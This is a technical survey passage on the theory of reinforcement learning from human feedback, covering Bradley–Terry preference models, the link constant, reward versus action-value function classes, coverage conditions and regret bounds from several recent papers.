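# Function approximation in reinforcement learning from human feedback: action-value functions and reward models

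## Preferences, value functions and why a function class must be chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system to behave as people want when nobody can write down a numerical reward for that behaviour. People compare pairs of behaviours and pick the one they prefer in each. A learning algorithm then turns those choices into a policy, a rule for selecting actions. Researchers have applied these methods to robots, games and, most visibly, large language models. Wu and Sun (2023) give the usual motive in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. A person can hardly rate every token (word fragment) of a generated text, but can compare two finished texts.

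Human choices cover only the pairs that people compared, but a useful policy must also handle cases outside those pairs. The learner generalizes to these cases by function approximation. Its designer fixes a set of candidate functions in advance, such as all neural networks of a given shape, and the learner searches that set for one that fits the choices. The designer also decides whether the function will be a reward model, which scores what happened, or an action-value function, which predicts the reward still to come after an action. Both can be used to obtain a policy, but they require different knowledge of the environment, and theorists have proved different guarantees for them.

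### The decision process

The standard setting is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). Each episode starts in a state s₁ and runs for a horizon of H steps. At step h the learner sees the state sₕ, picks an action aₕ and earns a reward rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) between 0 and 1. The next state is drawn from a transition distribution Pₕ(· | sₕ, aₕ), which depends only on the current state and action. The sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards, r(τ), is its return. The learner observes each reward in ordinary reinforcement learning but none in RLHF, where the rewards are a hypothesis about what explains a person's choices.

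A policy π assigns to every step and state a probability distribution over actions. Its value Vₕ^π(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s and following π. Its action-value Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same expectation with a as the first action and π afterwards. The difference Qₕ^π(s, a) − Vₕ^π(s) is the advantage of a. For the optimal policy a star replaces π, and the values obey the Bellman equation:

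Qₕ*(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁*(s′)], with Vₕ*(s) = max over a of Qₕ*(s, a),

where s′ is the random next state and the value after the last step is zero. Suppose an action earns 0.2 now and leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Its action-value is 0.7. If the best alternative in the same state is worth 0.9, the state is worth 0.9 and the action has an advantage of −0.2.

The right-hand side of the equation can be computed for any function f, not just Q*, by replacing Vₕ₊₁*(s′) with the largest value of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′) over actions a′. The result is a new function Tf, the value of the present step implied by f's values at the next step. T is the Bellman operator, and the difference between f and Tf is the Bellman error, which is zero for Q*. A learner that has Q* needs no further planning because it can follow the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest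 value in each state.

*From r to Q* (2024) explains how text generation fits this scheme. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition is deterministic, so the Bellman equation needs no expectation over next states. An end-of-sequence token ends the episode. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that most classical RLHF instead treats the problem as a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the only state and the entire response is a single action. With H = 1 there are no future rewards to predict, so Q* and the reward are the same function. A reward model and an action-value function therefore differ only when the response, or the robot's run, is treated as a sequence of steps.

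### What a comparison reveals

To connect choices with returns, most of the literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model, from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons:

P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Under the logistic curve σ, two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely to be preferred. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any increasing link function Φ in place of σ. Both versions assume that each trajectory has a single score, which rules out circular majorities, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

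Only the difference in returns enters the formula. Adding 5 to the return of every trajectory leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. In language-model data the two responses usually share a prompt, in which case adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhan and colleagues had to account for this in their algorithm, which subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution when it scores a policy under a candidate reward. It does so because the data bound the error in the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not the error in a single trajectory's reward.

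Comparisons of whole trajectories may also fail to reveal how a return is divided among its steps. If every trajectory that enters a corridor also leaves it, a reward of 1 for entering and a reward of 1 for leaving produce identical returns, so no such comparison can distinguish them.

The size of a difference does show, through how often people's choices go against the better trajectory, but only where the link curve has some slope. The link constant κ measures the worst case. It is the inverse of the smallest slope of Φ over all possible return differences. For the logistic curve,

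σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/((1 + e^(−x))(1 + e^x)) = 1/(e^x + 2 + e^(−x)).

The slope is greatest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4, and falls off on both sides. With step rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and H and differences between −H and H, so the flattest points are the two ends and

κ = e^H + 2 + e^(−H).

Wu and Sun give the same formula, which comes to about 150 at H = 5 and about 22,000 at H = 10. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, state κ = 2 for the logistic link. That cannot be right, because the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so κ must be at least 4. The value 2 is correct for the linear link (x + 1)/2 on differences between −1 and 1, which Wu and Sun list next to the logistic one.

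When κ is large, some comparisons provide little information about the size of a reward difference. For example, if two trajectories beat a third by 9 and by 10 in total reward, then in 10,000 comparisons with the third, the first would lose about 1.2 times and the second about 0.5 times. Ranking the two this way takes tens of thousands of labels, whereas comparing them directly, where the difference is 1, would probably take a few dozen. The number of comparisons in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee grows with κ², which at H = 10 is a factor of nearly 500 million.

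An algorithm can avoid exponential dependence on the reward range if it can choose which responses to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to a step in the usual proofs that converts an error in predicted preference into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of σ. The division is harmless when the two responses have similar rewards, but it greatly magnifies the error when their rewards are far apart, as happens when an algorithm keeps comparing its improving policy with a weak reference policy. Their algorithm draws the second response from an opponent policy that stays fixed within each training interval and is replaced by the newly trained policy at the end, so the pairs stay close enough in reward to be informative. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the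 reward range, which refutes an earlier conjecture that the exponential might be inherent. The result treats each whole response as a single action and does not cover learning from a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot choose the comparisons.

Rescaling the return can also keep κ small. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) normalises the whole return to lie between 0 and 1, for which the formula gives κ of about 5. But the logistic function then needs a multiplier on the return difference to express strong preferences, and the constants in the paper's bound depend on that multiplier. Whatever the units, if a person almost never picks the worse trajectory, it is hard to learn from their choices how much worse it is.

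### Why the learner needs a class

An unrestricted learner can choose any function from trajectories to returns. If one function fits the labels, changing its return for a trajectory that appears in no labelled pair gives another function that fits them equally well. The labels therefore give this learner no information about unseen trajectories, which are nearly all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, whereas Wu and Sun put the human feedback used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, at about 30,000 instances.

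Assuming that returns are sums of step rewards helps in a small environment. A maze with 100 squares and 4 moves has 400 square–move pairs, compared with about 10^12 sequences of 20 moves. If the reward of a move does not depend on the time, a table of 400 numbers determines every return. In the token-level MDP, this assumption alone does not restrict how responses can be scored. The state contains the full text so far, so each response ends in a state–action pair that no other response shares, and an unrestricted reward on the last token can reproduce any scoring. Anything the learner concludes about a new response therefore comes from the restrictions on its function class.

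Large state spaces are a problem even when the rewards are fully visible. In *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020) recall that, without further assumptions, the best possible algorithm needs roughly as many samples as the horizon H times the number of states times the number of actions before it performs nearly as well as the optimal policy. They give the size of Go's state space as 3^361, or about 10^172.

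The smaller a function class is, the more it helps. The size of a finite class is measured by the logarithm of the number of functions in it, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of remaining candidates. For an infinite class, theorists use the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within α of one of them everywhere. For example, there are infinitely many functions f(x) = θx with θ and x between 0 and 1, but the five with θ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 come within 0.1 of all the others. Up to logarithmic factors, Wang and colleagues give the logarithm of the covering number as the number of states times the number of actions for an unrestricted table, d for linear functions of d features, and d² for quadratic ones. Some papers instead count brackets, which are pairs of functions that enclose members of the class from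 below and above, and use that count in the same way in their bounds.

### What the class describes

Each function in a reward class is a candidate description of the person's judgement, while each function in an action-value class combines that judgement with the dynamics of the environment and optimal play from the next step on. In a maze where the person cares only about reaching the exit, the reward function is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. Moving a wall leaves the reward function unchanged but changes Q*, because the value of turning left depends on what lies to the left.

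A learner with a good reward model can predict what the person prefers, but it still has to plan, which requires the transition dynamics or a way to sample from them. A learner with a good action-value function can act greedily, but to predict how the person would compare trajectories, it must first recover rewards from the differences between successive values.

Zhan and colleagues use a function class for rewards and let a reward depend on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may have to remember the entire history. Feng and Fu use a function class for Q* directly. This assumes that rewards add up step by step, which is a mild condition for language models because their states already contain the history. Chen, Jia and colleagues use one class for each.

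Every guarantee then requires the class to be adequate in some sense. The simplest requirement is realizability, which means that the class contains the true function. For example, a class of reward functions that are linear in answer length does not satisfy realizability if people prefer answers of medium length. For an action-value class, many proofs also require completeness, which means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives a function in the same class or in a larger helper class.

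*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) stresses that adding functions to a class never breaks realizability but can break completeness. For example, suppose a two-step problem has one action at the first step, with reward 0, and two actions at the second, with rewards 0 and 1. The true values are 1 at the first step and (0, 1) at the second, and a class with just these functions is realizable and complete. If we add the candidate (0, 0.5) at the second step, the Bellman operator maps it to the value 0.5 at the first step, which is not in the class. The class is then no longer complete, even though it still contains the true values. Making a neural network bigger therefore does not guarantee completeness.

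Completeness matters because transitions can be random. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 1. Its correct value is 1/2, which has zero Bellman error, but the squared difference between 1/2 and the value of the next state is always 1/4. A learner that minimises this squared difference therefore penalises correct functions for the randomness of the transitions. Chen and Jiang describe the standard fix, which estimates this noise with a second regression and subtracts it. That regression succeeds only if its class contains Tf, which is what completeness requires. When transitions are deterministic, there is no noise to subtract, and Chen, Jia and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that needs only realizability of the action-value class. Fitting a reward model to comparisons does not involve the Bellman operator, so it does not require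 completeness.

### Measuring success and coverage

Theoretical guarantees are usually stated as bounds on regret or sample complexity. Regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds of learning, of the policies used relative to the optimal one. In preference learning each round runs two policies, and the usual definition counts both, so 100 rounds in which each policy falls short by 0.1 give a regret of 20. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or comparisons after which the learner can, with high probability, output a policy within ε of the best. A regret that grows like the square root of the number of rounds translates into a sample complexity of order 1/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the data needed. Wu and Sun count labels separately, since a learner can run episodes without asking anyone to judge them.

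Both quantities depend on whether the data cover the state–action pairs that matter. For a fixed dataset, concentrability measures this coverage as the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state–action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Chen and Jiang's guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset with visible rewards scale linearly with this coefficient and with the logarithm of the size of the function class, and do not depend on the number of states.

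The coefficient can be far too pessimistic if it has to hold for every policy, as *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) shows with a two-armed bandit. Suppose 99% of the data come from the good arm. The ratio is about 1.01 for the policy that always picks the good arm, but the policy that always picks the bad arm raises the coefficient to 100, even though there is no reason to follow that policy. Later work, including that of Zhan and colleagues, requires only that the data cover the policy the learner is meant to match.

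When comparisons are between whole trajectories, the mismatch between the target policy and the data can be much larger than at any single step. Suppose the data were collected by choosing left or right with a fair coin at each of 10 steps, and the target policy always goes left. The policy goes left twice as often as the data at each step, but its whole trajectory is 2^10 = 1,024 times as frequent as in the data. Zhan and colleagues proved that bounding the per-step ratio (per-step concentrability) is not enough in general. In some problems where this ratio is bounded, the learner's expected shortfall stays above a fixed level however many comparisons it receives, even when rewards add up over steps.

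A learner that collects its own data has no fixed dataset whose coverage can be measured. For this setting, *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) introduced coverability, the concentrability that the best possible data distribution would achieve. The coverability of the two-armed bandit is 2, achieved by splitting the data evenly between the arms, however lopsided any actual dataset is. Coverability never exceeds the number of states times the number of actions and can be far smaller. In a video game whose screen images all derive from a few hidden situations, it scales with the number of situations rather than the number of images. Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability and completeness together suffice for efficient exploration when rewards are visible, even though the learner does not know the ideal distribution. Another measure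 of how hard exploration is, the Bellman eluder dimension, depends on the Bellman errors of the function class instead.

Token-level text generation looks intractable by this standard if every policy is allowed, because coverability then equals the number of possible responses. Each response has its own final state–action pair, some policy produces that response with certainty, and no data distribution can do better than covering these final pairs evenly. A class of N policies, however, has coverability of at most N, because an equal mixture of the N policies visits every state–action pair at least 1/N times as often as any one of them does.

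## Learning a reward model from comparisons and planning with it

A learner that uses a reward class first fits a reward function to the comparisons, then looks for a policy with a high expected return under that function. Papers from 2022 and 2023 established the basic theory, both for learners that explore and for learners that have only a fixed dataset. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the number of labels the guarantees require and extended the guarantees to labels from several people who apply different standards.

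### Fitting rewards by maximum likelihood

Each candidate r in the reward class assigns a probability to every label in the data, namely σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻)), where τ⁺ is the trajectory the person preferred and τ⁻ the one they rejected. The log-likelihood of r adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all N comparisons:

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate r̂ is the candidate that maximises L. When returns are linear in known features of the trajectory, finding r̂ is logistic regression on the differences between the two trajectories' features, which is a convex problem. A neural network can be trained with the same loss, but gradient descent may not find the maximiser, so theorems that assume an exact maximiser describe an idealised version of what practitioners run.

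A single best fit conceals how much the data leave open. Zhan and colleagues therefore keep every candidate that fits nearly as well:

R = {r in the class: L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ}.

The slack ζ is proportional to log(𝒩/δ), where 𝒩 is the number of brackets needed to cover the class and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. For a linear class with d features, ζ is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. If the class contains the true reward function r*, then R also contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. More data shrink R because a wrong candidate's shortfall grows in proportion to N while ζ grows only logarithmically, but this growth in the shortfall requires data that include pairs on which the candidate is wrong.

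Suppose a person has compared each of two responses, B and C, with a third response, A. B won 70 of its 100 comparisons, and C won 3 of its 4. With r(A) fixed at 0, the best fit is r̂(B) = log(70/30) ≈ 0.85 and r̂(C) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. With a slack of 2, the set R allows r(B) between 0.42 and 1.30, and r(C) between −1.0 and 4.2.

A planner that maximizes r̂ picks C based on only four labels. A pessimistic planner values each response at the low end of its range and picks B. An optimistic planner uses the high end and tries C, which soon produces the missing labels. Optimism suits a learner that can collect more data, because the next labels will correct a mistake. Pessimism is safer with a fixed dataset, because there will be no new labels to correct a mistake.

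The fit also depends on knowing the link function. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that comparisons can leave the optimal policy undetermined if the link is unknown or its slope has no positive lower bound. The slope matters because comparisons from a labeller who never errs reveal only a ranking of outcomes. For example, one action might lead to a middling outcome for certain, while another leads to the best or worst outcome with equal probability. The right choice depends on whether the middling outcome is worth more than the average of the other two, which can't be determined from a ranking. The theory therefore relies on labellers making mistakes in a known pattern.

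### What planning needs besides rewards

The expected return of a policy π is

J(π; r, P) = the average of r(τ) when π acts and the transitions follow P.

The reward function is only one component of a Markov decision process. Even a perfect reward model is not enough to decide whether a delivery robot should take an icy shortcut, because the decision also depends on how likely the robot is to slip there, which the transition function P specifies.

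A designer can supply this missing knowledge in several ways. The transitions may be known, as in text generation, where each action appends a token. The learner may fit a class of candidate transition functions to the steps it has observed. Or it may pass the fitted rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that approximates Q* with an action-value class and never models the transitions explicitly. Chen, Jia and colleagues instead fit the reward and action-value classes jointly. A transition class must be realizable, but an action-value class usually has to be complete as well, so a reward-based learner that plans with an action-value class usually needs the completeness assumption that reward fitting avoids. Even with the known transitions of text generation, the planner still has to search an enormous set of responses, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

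The choice of reward class also affects planning. In a class of per-step rewards, r(τ) is a sum of terms rₕ(sₕ, aₕ). At each step, the best policy then needs only the current state, and a planner with known transitions can find it by working backwards from the last step with the Bellman equation. A class of whole-trajectory returns allows any function of τ. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 if it visits both the kitchen and the bathroom, and 0 otherwise. In the hallway, its best move depends on which rooms it has already visited. The planner must therefore search among policies that depend on the entire history, which is a far larger set.

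Whole-trajectory classes can also be far larger. The maze, for example, has 400 step rewards but 10^12 sequences of moves. Still, the freedom to score whole trajectories is sometimes necessary. Zhan and colleagues point out that all the benchmarks in RL4LM, a suite of text-generation tasks, score entire texts. Per-step rewards can also express these scores in the token-level MDP, because its states hold the full text. In the cleaning example, per-step rewards could express the whole-trajectory score only if the designer added the robot's history to the state.

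### Exploring optimistically

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) describe their result in *Human-in-the-loop* as the first theoretical result for preference-based reinforcement learning with general function approximation. Earlier bounds grew with the number of states and actions.

Their algorithm fits a preference function f(τ¹, τ²), the probability that a person prefers τ¹ to τ². The only requirement is that f(τ¹, τ²) and f(τ², τ¹) sum to 1. Any reward class combined with a link function yields a class of such preference functions, so the result covers reward models, but it also allows circular preferences that no reward can express. The algorithm seeks a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy always exists if policies may randomise.

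The learner fits f by least squares on the observed labels and keeps all functions whose predictions on past pairs are close to those of the fit. It does the same for a class of transition functions. Transition learning normally targets the current value function estimate, but here the learner observes no rewards from which to build one. Chen and colleagues instead target, at each state and action, the next-step value function on which the remaining transition candidates disagree most.

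In each episode, the algorithm keeps every policy whose estimated chance of beating each rival is at least one half once a bonus is added for uncertainty about preferences and transitions. Of these policies, it runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain, and a person labels the resulting pair. The policies it keeps can be bad only to the extent that the learner is still uncertain, so the regret of an episode is at most of the order of the uncertainty that its label helps to remove.

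Turning this into a bound requires knowing how long the uncertainty can last, which the eluder dimension measures by counting surprises. A new comparison is a surprise at scale α if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier comparisons, with squared differences that sum to at most α², but differ by at least α on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which every comparison is a surprise at the same scale α′ ≥ α. For a linear class with d features, it is about d, up to logarithms, because agreement on comparisons that span all d directions forces agreement everywhere. For an unrestricted table of returns, it is about the number of trajectories, because knowing the returns of all the other trajectories does not determine the return of a new one.

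After K episodes the regret is, up to logarithms, at most of order

√(d_P · H · K · log 𝒩_P) + √(d_F · K · log 𝒩_F),

where d_P and 𝒩_P are the eluder dimension and covering number of the functions that the transition class induces, and d_F and 𝒩_F are those of the preference class. The preference class must contain the true preference function and the transition class the true transitions. Completeness plays no part.

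Regret here is lost winning probability, so it is not directly comparable with regret in returns. The regret bound depends on the link constant κ through the eluder dimension, although κ does not appear in the formula. For logistic preferences over d features, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by d times the square of the ratio between the logistic function's steepest and flattest slopes. The steepest slope is 1/4, so the ratio is κ/4 and the regret bound grows in proportion to κ. The bound is independent of κ only if the preference probability itself is linear in the features.

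In that linear case, with d_P features for transitions and d_F for preferences, the bound becomes d_P√(HK) + d_F√K. Chen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than order (d_P + d_F)√K on every such problem, which leaves a gap of only √H. The algorithm's serious weakness is that it is computationally inefficient, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it has to compare history-dependent policies with all the alternatives.

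### Turning comparisons into rewards for an ordinary algorithm

Wang and colleagues placed an interface between the labeller and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm instead of building a new exploration algorithm. Through the interface, the existing algorithm receives approximate numerical rewards as if they came from the environment.

The learner first runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed baseline. Whenever the reinforcement learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the remaining reward candidates agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within a tolerance. If they do, it returns any candidate's value without requesting human labels. If not, a person compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface inverts the link function to convert the share of wins into a reward difference. For example, 73 wins in 100 correspond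 to a difference of about 1. The interface then discards the candidates that do not fit the differences measured so far.

Each disagreement is a surprise in the sense of the eluder dimension, so only about d_R of them can occur, where d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class with an added constant. Let g be the error in rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates. Measuring one difference accurately enough takes of order d_R·κ²/g² labels, and the total is therefore of order

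d_R² κ² / g²,

up to logarithms. The number of episodes is the same as the algorithm would need with visible rewards. Human effort depends on how complex the reward class is, and otherwise only on the tolerance g.

The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore a qualified no. The reward class must contain r*, and the link function must be known and have a slope bounded away from zero. The reinforcement learning algorithm must also tolerate small reward errors, which is a mild condition. In a problem with a small table of states, a tolerance of order ε/H suffices for a policy within ε of the best. The repeated comparisons are a bigger problem in practice, because they must be independent draws and a person who sees the same pair again will probably repeat the earlier answer. Wang and colleagues express a similar doubt about ranking many copies of the same two items at once.

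Comparing every trajectory with τ₀ also requires many labels under the logistic link, because a random trajectory is a weak reference for an improving policy. The κ² factor in the label count reflects this.

The reduction needs a second function class, either for action values or for transitions. If people compare single state–action pairs by their immediate reward, the interface can be used with GOLF, an optimistic algorithm that searches an action-value class. GOLF needs that class to be realizable and complete and to have a small Bellman eluder dimension d_BE. The combined method uses on the order of d_BE·H⁴·log|F|/ε² episodes and d_BE·d_R²·H²·κ²/ε² labels, where |F| is the number of functions in the action-value class. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues switch to OMLE, an optimistic algorithm that fits a transition class by maximum likelihood. The method then uses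 on the order of d_R³·κ²/ε² labels.

The interface avoids the drawbacks of two simpler designs. In the first, the learner requests labels on every trajectory it generates, so human work grows with the number of episodes and training halts at each step to wait for answers. In the second, the learner fits the complete reward model before any reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues argue that, without good data to start from, collecting suitable comparisons for this second design is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

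### Pessimism on a fixed dataset

When the comparisons already exist and the learner cannot request more, Zhan and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst case. Let G(π, r) be the expected return of π under r, minus the average of r over a reference distribution of trajectories. With known transitions, their algorithm returns

π̂ = the policy that maximises the minimum of G(π, r) over all r in R.

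A short argument explains why the data need to cover only the policy that the learner wants to match. Call this target π_tar, and let r′ be the candidate in R under which π_tar looks worst. If R contains r*, then

G(π̂, r*) ≥ min over r of G(π̂, r) ≥ min over r of G(π_tar, r) = G(π_tar, r′).

The middle step holds because π̂ maximises the worst case over R. So π̂ falls short of π_tar by at most G(π_tar, r*) − G(π_tar, r′), which is the error of the candidate r′ on the target policy relative to the reference. Errors on other policies do not affect this bound. If a candidate greatly overrates a policy that the data never visited, another candidate in R will probably rate that policy low, which lowers its worst-case value and makes it less likely to be chosen.

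The data must still control the error on the target. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient C as the largest ratio, over the reward class, between a candidate's error on the target relative to the reference and its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most of order

C · κ · √(log(𝒩/δ)/N).

The reward class must contain r* and consist of bounded functions. It may contain whole-trajectory returns, and it does not have to be complete.

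The coefficient C depends on the reward class, and restricting the class can make it much smaller. In the earlier problem with ten left-or-right choices, fair coin flips produced the data and the target policy always goes left. With the data distribution as the reference distribution, C² is about 500 if the class allows every function of the trajectory, but 5 if each step has its own unknown reward for going left. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with C², which is about a hundred times smaller for the per-step class.

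The reference distribution can also provide a safety guarantee. If the learner uses the distribution of one of the two trajectories in each pair as both the reference and the target, C is zero. The learned policy then does, with high probability, at least as well as the behaviour that produced those trajectories, however poorly the data cover better policies.

Learning can fail even when the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose that an episode has two steps and that every trajectory in the data goes either left then right or right then left. Both actions appear equally often at each step, so the per-step ratio for a policy that always goes left is only 2. In one possible world, each left move earns 1 and each right move earns 0. In another, these rewards are reversed. Every trajectory in the data has a return of 1 in both worlds, so each comparison label is equally likely to favor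 either trajectory. The best policy goes left twice in the first world and right twice in the second. Because the data cannot distinguish the two worlds, any policy the learner chooses loses at least 1 out of a possible 2 in one of them. This kind of failure is behind Zhan and colleagues' proof that per-step coverage is insufficient.

They also proved a lower bound for data with bounded C_tr, the concentrability of whole trajectories. For large N, every algorithm has a shortfall of order at least √((C_tr − 1)/N) on some problem. Since C never exceeds √C_tr when the reference is chosen as above, the upper bound has nearly the best possible dependence on coverage and on the number of comparisons. The lower bound does not show that the factor κ is necessary.

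For unknown transitions, Zhan and colleagues add a transition class, fit it by maximum likelihood to the steps in the same trajectories, and take the minimum over the plausible transitions as well. The extra error is of order

H · r_max · C_P · √(log(H𝒩_P/δ)/N),

where r_max is the largest possible return, 𝒩_P is the bracket count of the transition class and C_P measures its coverage. Even with whole-trajectory rewards, it is enough to model one step at a time, and per-step coverage keeps C_P bounded. The reason is that the learner sees every transition separately but receives only one label for an entire pair of trajectories. (The same paper treats comparisons between single actions, which call for a class of advantages instead.)

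The max–min problem is hard to solve in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set R with a penalty on candidates that fit the labels badly, which gives a practical algorithm.

### Cheaper exploration and fewer labels

Optimistic exploration has a similar obstacle, because many algorithms with guarantees search for policies that maximise a measure of uncertainty, and this search is intractable even in small tabular problems. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces the search with a random draw, an approach Wu and Sun had earlier analysed for environments with linear dynamics.

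The method assumes rewards of the form θ·φ(s, a), with known features φ and an unknown vector θ of d numbers. In each round, the learner estimates θ by logistic regression and samples a random vector around the estimate, with the most spread in the feature directions that past comparisons constrain least. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy for the sampled reward, and a person compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. The sampled reward overestimates the value of the best policy with at least a constant probability, which is enough to make the learner explore.

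After K rounds, the regret in returns is of order √(κd³K), up to logarithmic factors. For environments with linear dynamics, this bound has a factor of d^(3/2), while Wu and Sun's has d³. A variant that only explores finds a policy within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² rounds, while the reduction of Wang and colleagues takes about κ²d³/ε². With the logistic link and a horizon of 10, the extra factor of κ is about 22,000.

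Much of the gain comes from a tighter analysis of the reward estimate. The learner's confidence region for θ is an ellipsoid around the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that its radius needs to grow only with √κ, rather than with κ as in an earlier analysis by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan. Both analyses use the same comparisons and logistic regression.

The reward class must be linear and contain the true reward function, a stronger assumption than in the earlier work. The theorem involves no transition or action-value class only because it assumes an algorithm that can nearly solve the decision problem for any θ. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for tabular and linear MDPs. For large neural networks, practitioners use methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy by small gradient steps and has no such guarantee.

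A second version of the algorithm uses experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative measurements, to save labels. The learner collects unlabelled pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would add a fixed amount of information about θ. It then selects the most informative pairs and sends them to the labellers in one batch, so several people can work in parallel. The number of batches grows only with d times the logarithm of K, and the regret bound worsens by a constant factor. In the worst case, the number of labels may not fall at all, since earlier work showed that regret of order √K can require a number of labels proportional to K.

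Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, and generated preferences from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, all versions performed about as well as PPO with the true reward, and the version with experimental design did best while using far fewer labels. The experiment supports the claim that the method is practical to run, but it is weak evidence about human feedback because the simulated labeller follows the assumed preference model exactly.

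### Labels from several imperfect sources

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every label follows one true reward function in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of K episodes, M sources, which may be annotators, experts or other models, compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from p*, the probability implied by the true reward. The only restriction is that each source's absolute deviations from p* add up to at most ω over all episodes.

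The learner fits a class of whole-trajectory rewards by weighted least squares, giving less weight to episodes about which it is very uncertain, since biased labels do most damage there. It also fits a transition class and plans optimistically. Both classes must contain the truth and have small covering numbers and eluder dimensions. The main result is a regret of order

√(K/M) + ω,

up to logarithms and factors for the complexity of the classes. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the larger of these two terms on every problem. More sources average out random noise, but they do not remove a bias that all of them share.

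An algorithm that pools the labels and ignores the bias can do much worse, with regret of order ω√K on some problems. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 10, the weighted method has a regret of about 60, while the naive one can reach 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The formula takes this simple form when the transitions are known. Unknown transitions add further terms, and extra labellers may not reduce them, because another label on the same trajectory gives no new information about the environment's dynamics. The regret also counts lost probability of beating the reference policy, which changes little once the learner is far ahead, where the link curve is flat.

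The budget ω is the most restrictive part of the model. If an annotator's preference probabilities are off by 5 percentage points in each of K episodes, ω is at least 0.05K and the regret guarantee grows linearly with K. The learner can approach the best policy only if the average deviation shrinks over time, which won't happen if the annotators' tastes consistently differ from the intended standard.

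## How an action-value function predicts a preference

The Bradley–Terry model predicts preferences from the total reward of each trajectory, so a learner that fits action-value functions to comparisons must convert each candidate function into returns before checking it against the labels.

Adding up the values along a trajectory counts later rewards several times. Suppose an episode of ten fixed steps gives a reward of 1 only at the last step. The value at every step is 1, so the ten values add up to 10, but the return is 1. The conversion has to subtract from each value the part that comes from later steps. The learner can do this exactly if it has the transition probabilities or the transitions are deterministic.

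### Known transitions

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the inverse Bellman formula:

rₕ(s, a) = Qₕ*(s, a) − E[max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁*(s′, a′)].

The same subtraction assigns rewards to any candidate f. Let Vₕ^f(s) be the largest value of fₕ(s, a) over actions a, with a value of zero after the last step. The implied reward is then

rₕ^f(s, a) = fₕ(s, a) − E[Vₕ₊₁^f(s′)].

Feng and Fu add up the rewards implied by f along each trajectory and apply the link function to the difference between the two totals. This gives the probability of each label under f, so the learner can rank candidate action-value functions by likelihood, as it would rank reward models.

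Each candidate f is the optimal action-value function for the rewards it implies. At the last step, f equals the implied reward. At each earlier step, f equals the implied reward plus the expected best value of the next state. With the transitions fixed, action-value functions and per-step reward functions therefore correspond one to one.

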